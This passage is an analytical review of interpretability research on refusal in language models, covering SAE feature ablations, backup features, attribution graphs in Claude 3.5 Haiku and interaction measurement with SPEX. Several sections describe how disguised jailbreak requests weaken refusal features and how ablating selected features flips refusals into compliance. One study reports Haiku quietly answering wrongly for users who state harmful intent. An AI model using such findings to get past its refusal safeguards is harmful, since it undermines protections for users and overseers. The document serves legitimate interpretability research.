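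Jailbreaks provide evidence that doesn't rely on editing the model's activations. When a disguised request succeeded, the refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama than for the same request worded plainly. When the disguise failed, they were only 18% and 10% weaker. The strength of a handful of features therefore correlates with whether the model refuses, at least among requests it refused when they were worded plainly.

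When one feature acts through another, removing both can look like an interaction even if the network only copies a number from one to the other. Suppose that a harm feature affects refusal only through a refusal feature. Removing either one lowers the refusal score by 4, and removing both also lowers it by 4, because the first removal already blocks the whole effect. The separate effects add up to 8, so there is a 4-point interaction by definition. It arises from the order of the features in the network and doesn't mean that the model combines evidence in a complicated way. Removing features from many layers at once will probably produce many interactions of this kind.

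### Searching for the features that refusal needs

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used the same two models and 861 harmful prompts. Without intervention, Gemma complied with 4 prompts and Llama with 71. For each prompt, the researchers searched for a set of features whose removal changed the refusal into compliance, then discarded the features that made little difference. They pooled the remaining "critical" features across prompts.

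| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical features | 110 | 2,538 |
| Critical features that were inactive on the prompts | 77 | 1,656 |
| Success rate after removing critical features | 70% | 33% |
| Successes when the inactive features were left alone | 372 prompts | 103 prompts |
| Success rate after the pairwise step described below | 57% | 31% |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features succeeded on no prompts in Llama and on 5 in Gemma, so the critical features matter to refusal. But in Gemma the search failed on about two thirds of the prompts.

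The totals of 110 and 2,538 are poor estimates of how many features refusal depends on. They combine the features for all the prompts, and any one prompt may need far fewer. They also combine features from many layers, each with its own dictionary, so a property that persists across layers can be counted several times. The difference between the models doesn't necessarily mean that refusal is more spread out in Gemma, because the researchers searched a much smaller pool of candidates in Llama, where removing more soon produced incoherent text.

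Most of the critical features don't appear to represent harm or refusal. According to automatic descriptions, 22 of Llama's 110 relate to punctuation and only 7 to harm, violence or safety, while 59 fit none of the researchers' categories. Some of the descriptions may be wrong. Removing features unrelated to refusal may also weaken it by damaging the model. In Llama, removing the critical features raised the prediction loss on general text from 2.46 to 3.35, whereas removing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. The increase in Gemma was much smaller, from 3.40 to 3.55.

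### The factorization machine

To find more features, Prakash and colleagues trained a factorization machine, a type of classifier that combines separate and pairwise effects. Its score is

ŷ = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and the last sum runs over every pair of features. The constant w₀ and the weights wᵢ form an ordinary linear probe. The pairwise term contributes only if both features are active, and its weight is the product vᵢ · vⱼ of two short lists of numbers, one for each feature. If the lists are (1, 2) and (3, −1), the weight is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1.

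A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, which is too many weights to learn from about a thousand prompts. With a list of 20 numbers for each feature, the classifier has to learn only 20,000 numbers to cover all the pairs. However, the pairs can't have arbitrary weights, because each feature uses the same list with all its partners.

Prakash and colleagues selected new features whose lists resembled those of the critical features. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the same data from Llama and selected the features with the largest weights. Removing the probe's features succeeded on 101 prompts, far fewer than removing the features selected with the factorization machine. They conclude that the features behind refusal interact in a fundamentally nonlinear way.

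### Does the comparison show that pairs matter?

The comparison is weak evidence for pairwise interactions, mainly because the two sets of features were ranked by different rules. The factorization machine's features had to resemble features that earlier ablations had already linked to refusal, while the linear probe's features were chosen without that information. Ranking by weight size can also favour features that indicate harmless text, and there is no obvious reason why removing those would stop a refusal. The gap between the two sets could therefore come entirely from the ranking. To isolate the effect of the pairwise terms, the researchers could have ranked both sets by similarity to the features already linked to refusal.

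Both classifiers also learned to separate harmful prompts from harmless instructions, not to predict refusal. The factorization machine was 98% accurate, but its pairwise weights only show which combinations of features distinguish the two kinds of prompt, not which combinations make the model refuse. Even for harmfulness, testing whether pairs matter requires measuring how much accuracy falls without the pairwise terms. The linear safety probe described in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) would suit this comparison because its higher-order terms are optional.

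The pairwise step didn't improve on the set before it either, as success fell from 70% to 57% in Llama and from 33% to 31% in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues attribute the drop to leaving out redundant features (critical features that were inactive at first). If so, the fairer baseline is the active critical features alone, which succeeded on 372 prompts in Llama and 103 in Gemma. Adding the features found by the factorization machine raised these numbers to roughly 490 and 270. The new features were therefore useful, but this doesn't show that pairwise terms were needed to find them.

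In Llama, the new features seem to work largely through the critical ones. Removing only the new features succeeded on 330 of the 372 prompts. It switched off an average of 12% of the active critical features and weakened the others by 81%. This looks like another chain, like the one from harm features to refusal features, and a chain doesn't require the model to combine evidence in pairs. In Gemma, removing only the new features succeeded on just 8 prompts. The researchers compared the factorization machine with the linear probe only in Llama, so whether the factorization machine would have an advantage in Gemma is unclear.

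### Backup features

The inactive features are better evidence of interactions. Removing a feature with an activation of zero should change nothing, but when the researchers did not remove these features, the number of prompts that succeeded fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues infer that removing the active features activates others, which then keep the model refusing.

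Two features act as backups when either can sustain a refusal without the other (an OR relationship), and their interaction is negative. If the refusal score is 4 when either or both features are available and 0 when neither is, their separate effects add up to 8 but their joint effect is only 4, so the interaction is −4. The sign reverses if researchers instead measure how far the score falls when features are removed, because removing either one alone doesn't lower it and removing both lowers it by 4. Studies that report opposite signs may therefore be describing the same backup.

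Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure the damage caused by removing parts of a model. Their main example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads contribute heavily to writing the name, but removing them lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

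Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can completely fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. If the backup is perfectly dormant, both can have the same activation, the same local influence on the output and the same zero effect when removed. To tell them apart, researchers have to remove the main components and check whether removing the candidate now has a larger effect. The change in its effect equals the sum of its interactions, of every order, with the removed components. When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by how much this effect grew, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

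Searching for refusal features by removing one at a time could therefore miss every backup. Backups are also a problem for the factorization machine. Two features that can each mark a prompt as harmful without the other should have a negative pairwise weight. But Prakash and colleagues select features with similar lists, which have a positive weight, so they would tend to rank such features last.

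When the researchers removed Llama's active refusal features, 74% of the inactive backup features for refusal became active on fixed parts of the chat format, and about 97% of these did so on the marker that opens the text. Llama reads from left to right, so activity at the first position can't depend on the request that comes later. These features may influence refusal, but at that position they can't be detecting that the request is harmful. Yeo and colleagues excluded this position from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large. Gemma's inactive features became active at a wider range of positions, which fits the idea of a backup better.

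For this follow-up, the researchers kept only prompts on which removing the inactive features alone had an effect. Removing truly inactive features should have no effect, so some of the features removed here may have been active at points that the first check missed, such as while the model was writing its answer. If so, they weren't dormant, and the drop in successes would be weaker evidence of backups.

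Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation for compensation in general. Suppose that a feature adds 3 to a score and a later component always subtracts a third of whatever the feature adds, leaving a total of 2. Removing the feature also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. This looks as if the later component had changed its behaviour to make up for 1 point of the loss, but it is still subtracting a third of what the feature adds, which is now zero.

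Ahmad and colleagues tested this idea on true-or-false questions in four models. They gradually reduced and then reversed the signal in one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's verdict, and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 components changed reliably and roughly linearly with the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction to it. Lines fitted to three levels of the signal predicted the contributions at levels in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

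The experiment didn't involve refusal, and a feature whose activation is exactly zero can't already be opposing anything. But an SAE feature's activation is zero whenever its input is below a cutoff. If removing other features shifts the model's activity smoothly, that input can cross the cutoff and the feature can appear to switch on suddenly. To distinguish a real backup from this effect, researchers would need to remove the active features gradually and record the model's underlying activity as well as the SAE features.

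### The register features of refusal

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, from November 2026, uses 784 factual questions to compare refusing for lack of knowledge with confabulating, or confidently giving a wrong answer. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended, and got 402 wrong.

An SAE splits the model's refusal direction into several features for the style and tone of a refusal. These include hedging about the present moment, official language, politeness, apology and the opening words. The refusals nearly always begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The feature for this opening was amplified on 30 questions that the model had originally got wrong, and such a phrase became the most likely start to the answer for all of them.

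The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but amplifying it never produced an apology. A refusal direction can therefore be a sum of several features even though only one is known to cause the opening and the others may just accompany refusals. A classifier that gave each feature a weight would describe refusals accurately but misrepresent how the model produces them.

Changing the feature for the opening turned only about a third of the altered answers into full refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer the question. Supplying the opening words without changing the activations produced full refusals at about the same rate. The feature therefore seems to affect refusal only by selecting the first word, after which the model continues the text as usual. Studies that measure refusal by the probability of its first word could overestimate how much a feature controls refusal.

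The same search found no corresponding feature for confabulation among the dictionary's 32,768 entries. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topics, phrasing and answer format. Confabulation may not be a separate state in this model; the model may answer by default and confabulate when it lacks the fact. But the dictionary reproduced only about half of the variance in these activations, so a confabulation signal could exist in the part it left out. Other models may differ, since earlier work on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku found that they declined by default and that recognising a name suppressed this.

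### Causal handles and complete accounts

A feature causally affects refusal if changing it changes how often the model refuses. The Phi-3 and Qwen3 features meet this standard, as do the sets that Prakash and colleagues found. A complete account of refusal must also name all the features that matter and state how their effects combine, so that someone who knows their values can predict whether the model will refuse. These predictions must remain accurate when researchers intervene, which is difficult because backup features can take over when others are ablated.

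Researchers can test whether a list of features is complete by holding those features fixed and checking whether the behaviour stays fixed too. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that behaviour suppressed through SAE features could usually be restored while those features stayed fixed, mainly through the reconstruction error, which is the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to capture. A list of SAE features can therefore be incomplete even if it contains every relevant feature in the SAE.

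An incomplete list of features doesn't imply that the missing parts interact, since the reconstruction error might add a separate contribution to refusal. Prakash and colleagues tested whether removing a whole set of features succeeded, not how much each feature contributed, so their results can't settle how much of refusal is additive. To estimate that share, researchers would have to remove the same features one at a time and in many combinations on the same prompts, and record a graded refusal score each time. Ma and colleagues used this design to study subject–verb agreement.

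## Circuit tracing: how features combine inside the network

Ablation can show that a feature matters to refusal without showing how it combines with other features. Circuit tracing follows the computation from the words of a prompt through intermediate features to the answer. This is relevant to whether features' effects add up, because a transformer's design determines where features can only add and where they have to multiply.

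A network cannot do some tasks just by adding up contributions from separate features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose a feature should be active exactly when two numbers sum to 5, and its input is the sum of one contribution from each number. If the input exceeds the feature's threshold for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also exceed the threshold for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions. The network therefore needs an intermediate step with features for particular combinations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024, one such feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers that end in 5.

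### How attention multiplies features

An attention score is the product of a query from the current position and a key from an earlier one. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the activity at both positions as a sum of features and multiply out the result. If the current position has features with strengths aᵢ and directions qᵢ, and the earlier one has features with strengths bⱼ and directions kⱼ, then

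score = Σ aᵢbⱼ (qᵢ W kⱼ) + terms for constants and reconstruction errors

where W combines the head's query and key weights. The number in brackets is the same for every prompt. Each product of two features has order two, and a feature paired with a constant has order one.

The head then turns the scores into proportions with a softmax:

attention to position p = exp(score at p) / Σ exp(score at each position)

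A query feature paired only with a constant adds the same amount to the score at every position. This doesn't change the share of attention each position receives, so the feature can't affect where the head attends. Query features can redirect attention only by interacting with key features, which makes this kind of interaction unavoidable in a transformer.

Later steps can raise the order further. The softmax normalises attention across positions, so a feature that raises one position's score lowers the attention to all the others. The head then multiplies each position's share of attention by the information it copies from that position, which brings in another set of features. Many MLPs contain gated neurons, which also multiply two sums. These effects compound across layers. If every feature in an attention score is itself a product of two earlier features, the score has terms of order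 four.

The architecture allows a vast number of interactions between features, but a model may rely on only a few. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that a query feature for "Mary" interacted with a key feature for the word after "Mary", while features for the names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. Features from one pair interacted only weakly with features from the other, so the attention score was roughly a sum of the interactions within each pair. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, because several other pairs also contributed.

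Another of their examples meets a stricter test for interaction, an effect that changes sign. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku uses "concordance heads", which attend more strongly when two properties fit together, and "discordance heads", which do the opposite. Banana and yellow together raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while banana and red did the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

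### What an attribution graph holds fixed

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features contribute to a model's output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

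The researchers then hold three things at the values they had on the prompt: the attention proportions, the divisors that rescale the residual stream, and the transcoder's errors. With these fixed, the input to any feature t is exactly a sum over earlier nodes:

input to t = Σ aₛwₛₜ

aₛ is the strength of node s, and wₛₜ is the weight of its connection to t. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used transcoders to obtain an exactly linear graph for a given input, treating the choice of where to attend as a separate problem. Circuits can also be traced without transcoders, as Arora and colleagues do by working directly with MLP neurons.

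These graphs are additive by design, much as an SAE's decoder is. Suppose a head gives a word 80% of its attention in one prompt and 10% in another. If a feature on that word is equally strong in both prompts, its connection through this head will be eight times as strong in the first graph. Both graphs are additive, and neither shows that other features changed the connection, so interactions through attention appear only as differences between graphs.

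Published figures on how much these graphs recover measure several different things:

| Measure | Result | Fraction of what |
|---|---|---|
| Same most likely next token after replacing all MLPs | 50% in an 18-layer research model | Tokens that the original model predicted correctly with under 80% confidence |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% in the 18-layer model, 21.7% in Haiku | The MLP outputs, averaged over layers |
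| Completeness score | 0.80 in one example graph | Inputs to the graph's nodes, with more weight on important nodes |
| Replacement score | 0.61 in the same graph | Influence on the output along all paths through the graph |

The completeness score gives partial credit for every input that doesn't come from an error node. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that researchers can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt. Each score describes a single prompt, and neither is an additive share. Both treat positive and negative contributions alike, so two strong effects that cancel each other count as a lot of influence.

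Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so researchers prune it before they read it. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces completeness by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and one of 55 nodes had a completeness of 0.70.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. One layer after an intervention, the predicted and actual patterns of change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. They also kept attention fixed in their case-study interventions, so those tests couldn't reveal interactions in which one feature changes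 where a head attends.

Because of this limitation, a graph can omit the most interesting part of an explanation. Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. Its graph showed that the answer came from the "B" in the prompt, but not why the model had attended to B instead of A or C. Ameisen and colleagues say that many graphs are "essentially useless" for this reason. Kamath and colleagues later explained the attention by tracing the relevant scores to a "correct answer" feature on the key side and a feature for needing to answer a multiple-choice question on the query side.

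### Refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study several behaviours of Haiku, including refusal. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

In one case, Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. It would write one for either chemical alone, so the refusal depended on both words appearing together. A similar combination occurred inside the network when Haiku was asked directly for a bomb. Features for "bomb" and "make" together activated features for making a bomb, which activated features for dangerous requests. These helped activate general features for harmful requests and refusal, which made Haiku more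 likely to begin with "I", as its refusals usually do.

Lindsey and colleagues also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. Features for particular harms tended to feed into features for harmful requests in general. Yeo and colleagues found a similar chain from harm features to refusal features in Gemma and Llama. The influential features formed loose groups, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier. The effects of these features could still add together, as with multiple refusal directions.

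A disguised request gives better evidence that the combination matters. The disguise led Haiku to write the word "bomb" before it had represented the request as one for making a bomb. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb on that word, the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. This fits a mechanism in which later layers respond to the combination and hardly at all to the topic alone.

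In the same case, Haiku eventually stopped complying at the start of a new sentence, and features for new sentences appeared to help it do so. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model refused directly if they held attention fixed but kept complying if they let attention change. An additive graph misrepresented this intervention because it left out how the features affected attention.

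When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The refusal features were active just before the reply, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated them. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they can miss a feature that would have caused a refusal if another hadn't suppressed it. Both gaps probably matter most for unusual prompts.

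*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* takes a simpler approach with Gemma 2 2B. For three harmless prompts, it measures how quickly activity along the refusal direction in a middle layer changes as each SAE feature in an early layer grows. The most influential features included ones related to sexual content for a prompt about hugging, infectious disease for one about a bacteria experiment, and scams for one about getting paid by a client. Adding one of these features could make the model refuse, often for a reason that matched the feature's topic.

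The lists of the five most influential features for the three prompts have no feature in common, which suggests that a feature's effect depends on the rest of the prompt. If the refusal signal were a fixed weighted sum of early features, each feature would have the same rate of influence on every prompt, and the lists should largely match. But the evidence is limited because the researchers wrote the three prompts to be borderline cases, chose the early layer arbitrarily and added up influence over all the words in each prompt.

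### A worked example: withheld answers

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes an informal study of a behaviour related to refusal, in which a model gives a wrong answer to a user who has stated a harmful purpose. The researchers gave Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, whereas consistently choosing the wrong answer would have brought accuracy close to zero.

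In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one, so the harmful context had usually not changed which answer the model represented as correct. In many cases, the attention heads that normally select the answer were already attending to the wrong one, from which the researchers concluded that a late layer was not reversing the choice.

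The cause was a second interaction in those heads. Normally, a query feature for needing an answer interacts positively with the "correct answer" key feature. When the prompt contained harmful intent, another query feature, which the researchers call "refuse and redirect", also became active. On other text, this feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It interacted negatively with key features for harmful phrases, which lowered attention to the words where those features were active. It barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature.

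The negative interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random pairs of features in the same kind of head. If these values are normally distributed, about one random pair in 3,000 would be this low. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a large dictionary contains trillions of pairs and the researchers chose this feature partly for its strong negative interactions.

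The steering result is more convincing. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only in the query inputs of some middle-layer attention heads. Since the narrower intervention worked as well, the feature seems to act mainly by changing where those heads attend.

An example with invented numbers shows how one feature can control a pairwise mechanism. Suppose the correct answer normally has an attention score of 2 and the wrong answer a score of 0, so the correct one gets 88% of the attention that goes to the two. Suppose also that "refuse and redirect", with strength r, and harm detection on an answer, with strength h, together lower that answer's score by r × h. If r is 1, and h is 3 on the correct answer and 0.5 on the wrong one, the scores become −1 and −0.5, and the correct answer's share falls to 38%.

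Setting r to zero brings the share back to 88%, whatever the values of h. If h were the same on both answers, r would lower both scores equally and have no effect on the choice between them. An experimenter who changed only r would see one feature switch the behaviour on and off, and might wrongly conclude that it subtracts a fixed amount from the correct answer. To distinguish a fixed subtraction from an effect that depends on h, researchers have to change both features.

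When Anthropic's researchers changed the harm-detection feature, the results only partly fit the simple formula. In the invented example, raising h to 3 on the wrong answer or lowering it to 0.5 on the correct answer would restore the 88% share. In Haiku, raising harm detection on the wrong answer restored accuracy to 81%, but lowering it on the correct answer didn't reliably help. Steering harm detection also required changes in more layers, starting earlier in the network.

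One explanation Anthropic offers is that the model spreads its assessment of harm over several features and layers, so the interaction would look more like r(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …). Lowering one harm feature would leave the others in place, but raising one far enough on the wrong answer could outweigh them. The reconstruction error also interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers haven't fully characterised, so some of what matters on the key side may lie outside the dictionary.

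This mechanism partly fits both of the rival views. One feature is enough to control most of the behaviour, which supports the view that a few features matter, but its effect depends on what many other features represent about each answer. The interactions the researchers identified are only pairwise, so they are far simpler than the high-order effects that critics of interpretability expect.

It isn't clear how widely the mechanism applies. The same query feature interacted negatively with features for medical symptoms, a topic on which Haiku tends to send users to a doctor. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a request for a fake invoice. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. Further training must have created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions. Anthropic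 asks readers to treat the study as preliminary.

### Which connections matter on ordinary text

An attention head that selects answers in a multiple-choice test may have a broader role on other text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found that a head's behaviour across varied text rarely matches its role in a narrow task. None of the texts that most strongly activated an answer-selection head in Haiku were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to find whatever content the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, including labels in sentiment classification and turns in a dialogue. Different features were active in each setting, but the head's weights mapped them close together.

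Luger and colleagues think this head probably has one general function, though they aren't fully convinced. Another head clearly had three functions, linking the two halves of years such as 1776, the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. Even for this head, the feature pairs didn't show that, among years, it attended strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986.

To test a third head, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. This result depends on an interaction between city and country, because the same city is foreign in one list and belongs in another, so a fixed score for each city couldn't produce it. On ordinary text, though, many of the head's strongest examples didn't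 clearly fit the pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

Researchers would ideally read such interactions from the model's weights, without analysing each prompt separately. This is difficult because superposition can give two features a strong connection that serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Anthropic's team studied individual prompts mainly to avoid these weights.

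Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, and scored each connection for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the connection changes the model's output probabilities. Helpfulness is how much the prediction loss rises when the researchers remove the connection, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness.

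Strong connections weren't necessarily effective or helpful. When the model processed the "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", its largest direct connection from that token to an output promoted "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Other contributions outweighed it, and the model correctly predicted "E". This is a reason for caution about the 3.4 standard deviations in the study of withheld answers. That figure measures the strength of a connection, whereas the steering results show that the feature affects behaviour.

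Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the loss was about 3.3 nats at the end of training), and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. The most effective connections were almost all helpful, but those in the middle of the effectiveness range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

The remaining network was still complex. Keeping only 1% of the connections, roughly as many as the original model had parameters, seriously damaged its predictions. From a random sample, Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of connections provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but that reaching 99% takes nearly 14%, or about 45 million connections. They suspect that a better set of features would make the same model look sparser.

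These figures count connections and don't measure how much of the behaviour is additive, since effects can add or multiply whether the connections are few or many. The figures are also averages over ordinary text, so a connection that matters only in a rare refusal could be among the 70% that seem safe to remove. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a more direct link to behaviour, finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help to predict whether steering that feature will change what the model does.

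## Direct measurements of interactions among words and components

Attribution graphs trace interactions on single prompts, but they don't measure how much of a behaviour depends on interactions. To measure that, researchers can hide random subsets of a prompt's words, record the output each time, and estimate which words and combinations of words account for the changes. They can do the same with parts of the network by switching off attention heads instead of hiding words. The result is an estimate of how much of the change in output can be explained by adding up the separate effects of each word or head. This share applies to the particular features, inputs and output scale used.

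The main difficulty is the number of subsets. A text with n words has 2ⁿ subsets, and each needs its own run, so ten words take 1,024 runs, twenty take over a million and a hundred take more than 10³⁰. Measuring only combinations of five or fewer words doesn't help enough, since 100 words still form about 79 million of them.

### How SPEX and ProxySPEX reduce the number of runs

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that only a few terms in the Fourier expansion of the output are large (sparsity) and that those terms involve few words (low order). It chooses 256 masks that sort all the terms into 256 groups, so that the outputs give the sum of the terms in each group. If large terms are rare, most groups contain at most one, and when a group does contain one, its sum is close to that term's value.

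To identify the term, SPEX repeats the batch with some words switched, so that hidden words appear and visible ones disappear. Switching reverses the sign of a term if the term contains an odd number of the switched words. For example, the term for "never" and "fails" changes sign when either word is switched alone, but not when both are. SPEX uses the pattern of sign changes to work out which words are in the term. For a text of 1,000 words, switching one word at a time would take about 1,000 batches. SPEX chooses the switches with an error-correcting code and needs only 56 batches. Repeating this for three groupings brings the total to about 43,000 runs.

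The code is set up for interactions among up to about five words, so the search is unlikely to find larger ones. The low orders SPEX reports therefore result partly from its design. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can fail when the interactions aren't sparse.

ProxySPEX adds a third assumption, that interactions are hierarchical, so if a combination of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. To test this, Butler and colleagues took the largest terms from accurate SPEX fits, removed one feature at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller combination was also among the largest terms. It was in over 80% of cases, both for film reviews and for captioned images. ProxySPEX uses this structure by fitting a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same accuracy.

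A decision tree splits on one word at a time, so it tends to find a combination of words only if some of them also have effects of their own. Words combined by an AND have such effects, but words combined by an XOR don't. Butler and colleagues report that the trees did poorly in simulations with ten interactions of order five and no lower-order terms. ProxySPEX could therefore miss a behaviour that depends on a pure high-order interaction.

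### How much of the output is additive

Kang and colleagues tested two models on three tasks. DistilBERT, a small classifier, rated film reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B answered questions from HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph. They treated each word as a feature in the reviews and DROP, and each sentence as a feature in HotpotQA. As the output, they measured the classifier's raw score for the reviews and, for the questions, how likely Llama was to give its original answer.

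The researchers fitted each account on some masks, then measured its faithfulness, the fraction of variation it explained on 10,000 other masks. Because the test masks hide each feature half the time, the faithfulness of a purely additive fit estimates the additive share.

| Task and length | Additive | With pairs | With triples | Up to order four | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
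| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |

The dashes mark fits that would have taken too much computation. For short reviews, separate words explain 84% of the variation and pairs another 12%, so little remains for larger combinations. For short HotpotQA texts, separate sentences explain only 38%, while pairs add 25 percentage points, triples 14 and groups of four 7. We should expect this if the answer depends on several sentences at once.

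These results count against purely additive accounts of words' effects, but they offer little support for the view that behaviour depends on interactions of very high order. In the short texts, most of the non-additive part comes from pairs and triples. The evidence is less clear for long texts. In the longest reviews, additive effects leave 41% of the variation unexplained, and SPEX accounts for only 12 of those percentage points. The other 29 could come from high-order interactions or from many small pairwise ones.

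The evidence for sparsity is also weaker for longer texts. SPEX used an average of 370 terms for the shortest reviews and only 82 for the longest, while its faithfulness fell from 1.00 to 0.71. Longer texts have more possible interactions, so the drop in terms probably reflects the limits of the search more than a simpler model. For the shortest reviews, SPEX also used a large share of the possible terms, 37% on average. ProxySPEX is better evidence of sparsity because about 200 terms were enough to match its full faithfulness on reviews of 256 to 512 words. It outperformed additive fits by about 15–25% on average across four tasks.

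Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions SPEX found with human annotations. In a HotpotQA text of 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such annotations only list sentences. They can confirm that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that the model combines them in the way SPEX reports.

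*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives some causal evidence from a modified trolley problem. The trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini got the question wrong 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the word "trolley", which appears twice, but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" barely helped. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. Together, the words seem to have led the model to treat the question as the famous version of the puzzle. To confirm that all four were needed, the researchers would also have had to replace them in pairs and triples.

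### Interactions among attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied the same method to attention heads inside Llama 3.1 8B. In a group of three neighbouring layers, with 96 heads in total, they switched off 5,000 random subsets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. In layers 1–3, the heads contributed mostly separately. In layers 30–32, interactions were much more important, especially between heads in the same layer. Taking interactions into account also made it possible to remove more heads without losing accuracy than using an additive fit.

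This seems to conflict with the finding by Ma and colleagues that the effects of SAE features usually become more additive towards the output. The two studies used different units and different output scales. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct option has the highest score, so two heads can each have a fixed effect on that score and still interact in their effect on accuracy. Repeating the experiment but measuring the correct option's score instead of accuracy would show how much of the interaction comes from the scale.

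### When must interactions be sparse?

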